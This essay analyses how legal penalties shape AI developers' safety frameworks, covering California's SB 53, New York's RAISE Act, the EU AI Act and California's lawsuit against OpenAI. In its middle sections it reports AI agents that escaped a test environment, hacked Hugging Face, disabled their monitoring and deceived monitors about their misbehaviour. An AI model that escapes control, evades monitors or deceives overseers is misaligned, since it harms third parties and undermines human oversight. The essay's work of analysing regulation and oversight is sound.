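New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the Act in December 2025. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so it has not been enforced yet.

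Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws have stronger requirements than California's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties regardless of what a developer has promised. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold.

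Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, agree to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

A developer therefore gains less by weakening its framework in Europe than in California. If it deletes a promise to run a test, European law still requires it to assess the risk, and it has less evidence that it did so. In California, deleting the promise may end the legal obligation to run the test.

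### How large the fines are

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies each maximum to a hypothetical company with an annual turnover of $20 billion.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
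| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million | 0.05%, then 0.15% |
| New York, RAISE Act as signed | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| European Union, AI Act | $600 million | 3% |

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals 26 minutes of this company's revenue, and the largest European fine, $600 million, equals 11 days. California would have to prove 600 violations, each deserving the maximum, to match the European fine.

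Even a short delay can cost a company more than California's penalty cap. If a product earns $200 million a year, delaying it by one week to keep a promise would lose the company about $3.8 million in revenue.

SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a developer releases one model without three promised safeguards, a court might find one violation or three. It might also count each day the model stays on sale as a separate violation, in which case a month's delay in fixing the problem could cost the developer $30 million.

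### How companies kept their voluntary pledges

Before 2026, American developers faced no specific penalty for breaking a safety framework, though consumer law already covered deceptive statements. Their record in those years gives a rough baseline for judging SB 53.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%.

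The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A company may protect its weights well without publishing how, so these scores probably understate the companies' security. Scores on other commitments could be too high, because a company can describe a test publicly but carry it out badly.

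At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty eventually signed, and 12 had published a framework when Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed them in 2025. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Most lacked a clear point at which the company would stop development. The scores measure the quality of the promises, so a company with a low score might still have kept every promise it made.

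Google also disclosed late, publishing safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. Voluntary pledges produced many documents and some disclosure, but several signatories published nothing, and outsiders could rarely check what the others published. Scoring the same companies on the White House commitments again in 2027 would help show whether SB 53 made a difference, particularly if companies below the law's revenue threshold served as a comparison group.

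### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework.

The framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case they deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

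OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, OpenAI needed the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

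If OpenAI did leave out the safeguards, whether it broke its framework depends on how a court interprets the text and on what the model could do.

| Reading of the framework | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk alone requires the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| The safeguards are required only if both conditions hold | No breach | Breach |

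OpenAI therefore had to be right about both the wording of the relevant documents and the model's long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal safety group to assess the model, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

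The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already outperformed all other models on tests of independent work. This is some evidence that the later model had the ability, but a model can be the best available and still fall short of the level the framework refers to. Without a definitive test, the state would have as much trouble proving that the model had the ability as OpenAI would have proving that it did not.

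It is unclear whether courts should read an ambiguous framework for or against the company that wrote it. In contract disputes, courts often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, but when a criminal statute is unclear, they tend to favour the accused. A safety framework is like a contract because the company chose the words, and like a criminal statute because breaking it can lead to a fine. Excusing every ambiguity would give companies a reason to write vaguely, while reading every ambiguity against them might lead their lawyers to advise promising less.

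SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading statements, but the exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework. If OpenAI honestly misread its framework, the exemption might therefore protect it from a penalty for telling the public that it had complied, but not from one for releasing the model without the safeguards. A court could still consider good faith when judging how severe the violation was.

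OpenAI could have avoided the dispute with little effort. If it had published the narrower wording as an amendment before the release, with a justification, it would have had a much stronger case that it followed its framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

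The Attorney General's office told Fortune, which published Nolan's article, that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. By mid-November it had announced no penalty or finding over the release. This does not show that OpenAI complied, because the office may have decided that the case was too hard to prove or that other matters were more serious.

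### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting rule

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped an OpenAI test environment attacked Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although it looked like the kind of event the law was meant to bring to light. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack anyway.

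The Act recognises four types of critical safety incident, and most of them require serious harm to have occurred already.

| Type of incident | How it applies to the July attack |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No sign of harm on the required scale |
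| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported deaths or injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Arguable |

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count. A break-in in which an AI agent copied all of a hospital's records could therefore fall outside the definition if nobody was hurt.

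Deception is the only category that does not require actual harm, but it excludes behaviour during a test designed to produce that deception. One could argue that the exclusion should not apply to the OpenAI agents, because they were being tested on hacking ability, not on whether they would deceive their developer. The state would then have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, and that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

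The Attorney General later made allegations that come closer to this category. He wrote that OpenAI had developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also noted OpenAI's finding that agents working inside the company could disable their monitoring. These allegations cover more than the July attack, so they do not show that the state was wrong about that incident.

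A developer can also break its framework without causing a reportable incident. SB 53 requires the framework to cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI broke a specific promise in its framework about isolating such tests, the state could in principle have sought a penalty even though nobody was hurt. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside the law's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules, but did not explain why. One possible reason is that the law defines frameworks as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so OpenAI could argue that its framework didn't cover the security of an ordinary test.

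### What California sued over instead

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It argues in the nuisance claim that the danger to the public outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

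In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been minor, and IBTimes UK pointed out that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

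The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, which may or may not mean the framework it published under SB 53. A company can have hundreds of internal policies, such as rules on who may approve a test, and SB 53 makes them binding only if they are part of the framework.

Even if the policies in question were part of the framework, there are good reasons to prefer the other laws to SB 53. The only remedy SB 53 gives the Attorney General is a civil penalty. Under the laws cited in the suit, he can ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 leaves these remedies in place.

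The state could still use SB 53 in the case, although the caption of the complaint does not cite it and press accounts of the two claims do not mention it. A business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it violates another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could support the state's existing claim. The state would then be seeking $2,500 for a violation that could carry a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53.

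The table shows how much each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, could owe at $2,500 per violation, depending on how violations are counted.

| If the court counts | Number of violations | Penalty for each defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each known loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in the July attack | About 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each user who saw a misleading safety claim | 1 million (illustrative) | $2.5 billion |

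California courts have sometimes counted violations in a way that produces very large penalties. In a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, a court counted individual brochures and other communications and fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each. The company still owed about $302 million after an appeal in 2022. A general statement about safety testing is harder to count than a brochure handed to a patient, and the state would first have to prove that the statement was misleading.

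The investigation also shows how hard it is to get evidence from a developer. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn, and according to the complaint the company responded mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI denies being secretive and points to its published technical reports. If the Attorney General struggled to get details about a famous attack with a subpoena, he would probably find it harder to learn that a company had quietly skipped a test.

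Other authorities and campaigners have also relied on general laws. Fifteen state attorneys general cited consumer protection and privacy statutes in a letter to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies used the Unfair Competition Law against five developers. Bonta has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but his November suit names only OpenAI.

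When the state filed its suit, the public record contained no penalty under SB 53.

### Efforts to change the Californian law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that it would cover models during training and testing, and require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would fit this description. The legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after the request.

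In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for audits and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The laws may make audits more trustworthy, but a company that wants to hide problems can still refuse to be audited.

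Newsom then ordered state agencies to propose further changes by 16 November, which was also the day Bonta sued. The proposals were to cover independent checks on safety frameworks, placing outside evaluators in AI companies, a compulsory shutdown switch and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. He has also suggested he might call a special legislative session to consider them.

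Independent checks would make broken promises easier to detect, but they would not stop a developer from making weak promises. As reported, Newsom's order did not propose that the state approve the content of frameworks, and it did not mention the $1 million cap.

### How developers have changed their frameworks

Fines may lead companies to weaken their frameworks, as discussed earlier. Several developers have changed their frameworks since 2025, but some of the clearest weakening came before SB 53 existed.

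OpenAI's clause about adjusting its safety requirements in response to rivals, mentioned earlier, dates from April 2025. The following month, while preparing to release a model under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. No statute at the time penalised either company for breaking its framework, so competition and approaching releases can evidently weaken a framework even without the threat of a fine.

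Other changes in the same period made frameworks stricter. For instance, Google DeepMind added the risk of harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53.

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic also introduced public plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

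Anthropic has clearly weakened its commitment to pause. Inadequate safeguards used to be enough to require a pause, but now Anthropic must also be well ahead of its rivals. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI similarly read its own framework as requiring long-range autonomy as well as high cybersecurity risk before the commitment applies. Adding a condition makes a promise apply in fewer situations, even though it looks much the same.

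If Anthropic expected to keep developing models in circumstances where the old policy required a pause, the change also fits the definition of dilution. But SB 53 probably did not cause it, and fear of falling behind competitors is a better explanation. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The dropped pledge was in the voluntary policy, so breaking it would probably not have led to a fine for breaching a framework.

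A company with two documents can also limit the effect of a penalty by keeping its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and putting only what it is sure to achieve in the binding one. This need not make anyone less safe, and the company may speak more freely in a document that its lawyers do not have to defend. But the state could then fine it only for breaking the more cautious promises. The ban on misleading statements covers anything the company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it would still apply if the company falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy.

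OpenAI's reading of its framework in February 2026 is the change most likely to have been a response to SB 53, because it concerned a possible violation and OpenAI defended it by citing its compliance with the law. But OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report before the Midas Project made its allegation. If OpenAI had always read the framework this way, the company did not weaken the framework. Drafts and emails from before the release could show how OpenAI originally read it, but they are not public.

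After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. It had also paused some of its training for two weeks and begun to isolate its tests more strictly. The attack explains these steps better than the threat of a fine does, especially since officials had judged that SB 53 did not require a report. The rewrite will strengthen the framework only if it adds promises that an investigator could check, such as stopping a test whenever monitoring fails.

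| Change | Effect on the text | Most likely pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Weaker | Competition |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Weaker on insiders | An approaching release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Covers more risks | New research, or expected regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Weaker on pausing, more reporting | Competition |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Narrower, if its critics read the original correctly | A release that might breach the framework |
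| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | Depends on the new wording | The attack on Hugging Face |

These examples are too few to show that frameworks have weakened faster since SB 53 took effect, and competition also intensified over the same period. Comparing Anthropic's two documents would be a better test because the same company, with the same rivals, wrote both. If fines cause dilution, specific promises should disappear from the compliance framework faster than from the voluntary policy. A researcher could count the promises in each document that an outsider could check, such as a named test or a fixed deadline, and recount after every amendment.

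## How developers, staff and the public regard penalties on AI companies

Most of the evidence on how AI companies regard penalties comes from letters to politicians, press statements and lawsuits. These show what a company wants a legislature or court to do, which may differ from what its managers think is fair. The evidence on how doctors regard guidelines is more direct, because researchers have asked thousands of them.

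### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, the bill that Newsom later vetoed. OpenAI (2024) objected to who would enforce the bill and did not complain about the size of the fines. It argued that risks such as biological and nuclear weapons were a matter for expert federal agencies, not for California's attorney general or a new state board. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

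In Tyler's terms, OpenAI was disputing the enforcer's legitimacy. The argument was also convenient for OpenAI. No federal law imposed similar duties, so leaving the matter to the federal government would have spared the company any new penalty for the time being.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, and later backed the New York and Illinois laws. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 tougher. The following month its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules. He also wanted to require developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models broke into and seriously affected. He did not propose a penalty for companies that disobeyed.

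Lehane also promoted OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which appears to review that blueprint, points out that the government would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the company could release the model anyway. A company can therefore support "mandatory" rules that would rarely restrict what it does.

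Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because AI capabilities had recently jumped. The attack on Hugging Face also gave the company a reason to look responsible. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

Anthropic has been friendlier to state laws, but it also tried to limit their penalties. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to change SB 1047 so that it would punish companies for causing disasters, not for taking too few precautions. Legislators then replaced the bill's potential criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", as techyes reported.

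In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, three weeks before it became law. SB 53 allows fines even when nobody has been hurt, so Anthropic was accepting a kind of enforcement it had earlier resisted, though with much smaller fines. The company already published a safety framework, so the law required little new work from it. Anthropic also argued that without the law, companies might cut back their safety disclosures to compete.

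Meta refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Refusing did not exempt Meta from the Act's fines, so it was mainly objecting to the text of the code.

xAI has taken two states to court. It sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that this would expose trade secrets and compel speech. It sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, again partly on free speech grounds. Neither law concerns safety frameworks, and xAI did sign the safety chapter of the European code. The suits show that it is willing to fight state regulators, but they reveal little about how it regards fines for broken safety promises.

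### Did California single out OpenAI?

When California sued in November 2026, a spokesperson for OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This claim is about neutrality, the part of fair procedure that requires an authority to treat similar cases alike.

The claim has some basis. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web, and California has sued neither. But the cases may not be comparable. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the Attorney General's office says the attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. A fair comparison would need a count of such incidents at each company, using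 the same definition.

A regulator with limited staff has to start with someone, and a company that breaks the rules isn't excused because others broke them too. But OpenAI would have a stronger complaint about being singled out if California learned of equally serious incidents at other companies and did nothing.

Fair procedure also requires giving the accused a chance to respond. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, so OpenAI had several weeks to give its side before the suit. The state says the company obstructed its inquiries, OpenAI says it engaged constructively, and a court can now hear both accounts.

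It is harder to judge whether the state treated OpenAI with respect. Bonta blamed the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's safety engineers might take this as an accusation against themselves, which could weaken compliance, since Australian nursing homes complied less after inspectors humiliated their managers. But milder language might have suggested that the state regarded the attack as a technicality.

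### What staff have said

The best public evidence on staff opinion is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of leading AI companies, published on 28 July 2026. It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

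The open letter from frontier lab employees, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. It does not mention fines or liability. Signing it therefore indicates that an employee wants government help with coordination, but she might still oppose a fine for a skipped test.

Some of the signatories' comments collected in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) bear more closely on penalties. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted "binding regulatory oversight" and thought the risks too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that any slowdown would have to be internationally coordinated and enforceable.

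Others were warier of regulation. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. His colleague Joshua Achiam hoped that the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories commented publicly, so these remarks cannot show how common each view is.

The signatories were also a small minority of staff. One count, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. These percentages would understate support among researchers if the totals included many sales and office staff. Anthropic's share may be higher because its employees were more concerned about AI, but they also had less to fear from signing because their chief executive had signed the letter.

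Outside the companies, three Turing Award winners, a Nobel laureate and more than a dozen other academics said in 2023 that governments should hold developers legally liable for harms the developers could reasonably foresee and prevent, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Unlike a fine under SB 53, such liability would apply only after someone had suffered harm.

### What the public supports

Polls show strong public support for binding rules on AI, but none of those below included a direct question about fines. The table lists the closest questions.

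| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2025 | Americans | Mandatory safety measures, with approval by a government board before release, or no regulation | 73% for the measures, 7% for no regulation |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 American adults | Whether the federal government should be able to stop a company from releasing an AI system found to be risky | 80% in favour |
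| Verasight, June 2026 | The same adults | Who should generally have the final say when the government and a company disagree about safety | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Federal oversight of advanced AI, in eight different wordings | 59% to 78% in favour |

Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. The institute's later survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), varied the wording. Support was 19 points lower for the least popular version than for the most popular, but a majority supported every version.

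The 80% figure comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It is probably inflated, because the question omitted the size of the risk, who would find it and the drawbacks of a delay. Few people want to release something an authority has found risky. When Verasight asked about a disagreement between the government and a company, fewer than half of respondents sided with the government.

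Respondents may also have been willing to support almost any restraint on AI companies. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 69% supported making the companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, in a version of the survey that did not name the proposal's author, Senator Bernie Sanders. It also found very similar support for safety rules among Democrats and Republicans.

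Pollsters would learn more by asking whether a company should pay a fine for breaking its own published safety promise, even if nobody was hurt. They could then tell half of the respondents that the fine might lead companies to promise less. If support dropped sharply in that half, it would suggest that people wanted safer conduct more than punishment.

Public opinion affects whether officials can keep enforcing penalties, though it does not show whether the companies themselves regard the penalties as legitimate. Christine Parker found that Australian businesses lobbied against a regulator whose penalties they resented. Politicians can resist such lobbying more easily when voters support the rules.

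### Suspicions about motive

French doctors suspected that the RMOs existed to save money. People in and around the AI industry have different reasons to doubt the purpose of penalties.

New rules can protect large companies by burdening small ones more. A compliance team costing $10 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion but 2% at one earning $500 million. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, called the result a "moat" around firms such as OpenAI in an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that large companies could absorb compliance costs that start-ups often could not.

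The content of the laws gives this suspicion some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had passed. Established companies can easily comply with such laws because they already do what the laws require.

SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Lehane wanted national rules to cover only a "handful" of laboratories, so most start-ups would escape both. OpenAI also says that the stronger safeguards it wants to make compulsory have caused it "great cost and delays". Kimura accepted that such rules could favour large companies and still be necessary. The suspicion that they favour large companies would be better founded if California lowered the revenue threshold, or if compliance costs led small companies to avoid growing past it.

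A lawsuit against a famous AI company brings an attorney general publicity, and polls suggest voters would approve. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. An ambitious official might therefore sue even when a quiet negotiation would improve safety sooner.

Politicians also have strong reasons to leave the industry alone. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Hochul's cuts to New York's fines favoured the companies. Politicians can benefit from justified lawsuits too, so popularity alone doesn't show that a penalty is political. A better sign would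 be officials suing unpopular companies while ignoring worse conduct by popular ones.

The suspicion that penalties punish candour follows most directly from the design of SB 53, because a company that makes more promises has more to break. Suppose one developer makes 100 specific promises and has a 99% chance of keeping each, while another makes five and has a 90% chance of keeping each. On average, the first will break one promise and the second 0.5. If the state detected every breach and obtained the maximum fine of $1 million for each, the first developer would expect to pay $1 million and the second $500,000, even though the first is far more reliable.

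Disclosure can have a similar effect. In September OpenAI published a policy of reporting incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In November Bonta cited the 80 losses of control that the company had admitted to his office. A rival that checked less carefully might have had fewer incidents to report.

A promise that a company can break without penalty gives others little assurance. A careful company can accept the risk of a fine that a careless one would expect to pay, so a penalty can help the public tell them apart. Voluntary disclosure has also been unreliable. Reuters reported that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had discovered them.

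A court can reduce the unfairness by setting smaller fines for minor breaches, since SB 53 requires it to consider severity. Legislators could reduce it further by requiring every large developer to make the same basic promises. They could also punish a company more heavily for an incident it concealed than for one it reported promptly.

### Rules that bind rivals too

Many people in the industry say that companies would slow down or spend more on safety if their competitors had to do the same. A Google DeepMind employee told a reporter that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that the industry might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

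Suppose a company must delay a model for a month to finish the tests it promised. The delay costs $50 million if its rivals delay too, but $300 million if they release their models and take its customers. If only this company faces a $100 million fine, it will pay the fine and release the model. If every company faces the same fine, delaying is cheaper than paying it only for a company that expects its rivals to delay too.

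A $600 million fine, the European maximum for a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, would make delay cheaper in either case, but a $1 million fine, California's maximum, would not. SB 53 also holds each company only to its own promises, so a developer that promised a month of testing would still compete with one that promised a day.

On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to negotiate a joint plan, verifiable by outsiders, for pacing development (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said the technology was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not regard the plan as a replacement for legislation. Antitrust law might be an obstacle, since competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

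Companies have an incentive to exaggerate this argument. A company gives up nothing by promising to accept strict rules once every rival is bound if some rivals, such as those in China, are unlikely to be bound soon. The argument is more convincing when it comes from a company that supports fines on all American developers now.

### The case for self-policing

The White House has instead chosen a voluntary agreement that creates no legal penalties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

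Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls on its models during training and use, including checks that they do not hack other systems
- an internal team that tests whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The accord goes further in one respect than SB 53, which does not require an outside auditor. Self-policing also has practical advantages, because companies know their own models better than officials do and can change a test in a week, while a legislature may take a year. American nuclear operators seem to share their mistakes more freely because their industry body keeps its reports confidential. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful if customers will not buy systems they distrust.

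Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient evaluator, much as members of Responsible Care could pass audits while setting modest goals. The internal teams also depend on managers to listen to them. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

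Not all signatories considered the accord sufficient. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reported, but Amodei called it only "a start". Three weeks earlier, Lehane had written that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them. The accord says its measures could later become law. If companies believe this threat, they may comply to avoid regulation, as some American industries have done. Their compliance would then be weak evidence that self-policing works without the possibility of penalties.

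### How to find out what staff would do

No published study appears to have measured how penalties would affect the conduct of AI developers' staff. An independent research group could begin with an anonymous survey in which engineers read about a company that wants to release a model before finishing a promised test. The researchers would randomly assign each engineer to one of four versions:

| Version | Penalty for releasing without the test |
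|---|---|
| No fine | None |
| Own promise | $1 million for breaking the company's own framework |
| Common rule | $1 million under a rule that binds all large developers |
| Large common fine | 3% of turnover under the same common rule |

The engineers would say whether they would insist on the test, report a colleague who skipped it, or advise the company to delete the promise, and whether they thought the penalty fair. If more of them chose deletion in the "own promise" version than in the "no fine" version, that would suggest that fines encourage companies to weaken their promises. If they accepted the common rule more readily than the fine on the company's own promise, that would support the argument about binding rivals.

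Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% between two versions would take about 385 people per version, or 1,540 across all four. That is roughly 6% of the employees in the count of signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers would have to recruit people who had not signed open letters as well, because those who had may be unusually worried about AI.

Engineers may not do what they say they would do, so a company could also run an experiment on real work. It would tell some randomly chosen teams that the law requires a safety test, and tell others only what danger the test is meant to find. Outside experts who did not know which explanation each team had heard would then rate how thoroughly it had tested the model. If the teams told about the law tested less thoroughly, that would be the first direct evidence that legal penalties can crowd out professional care inside an AI company.
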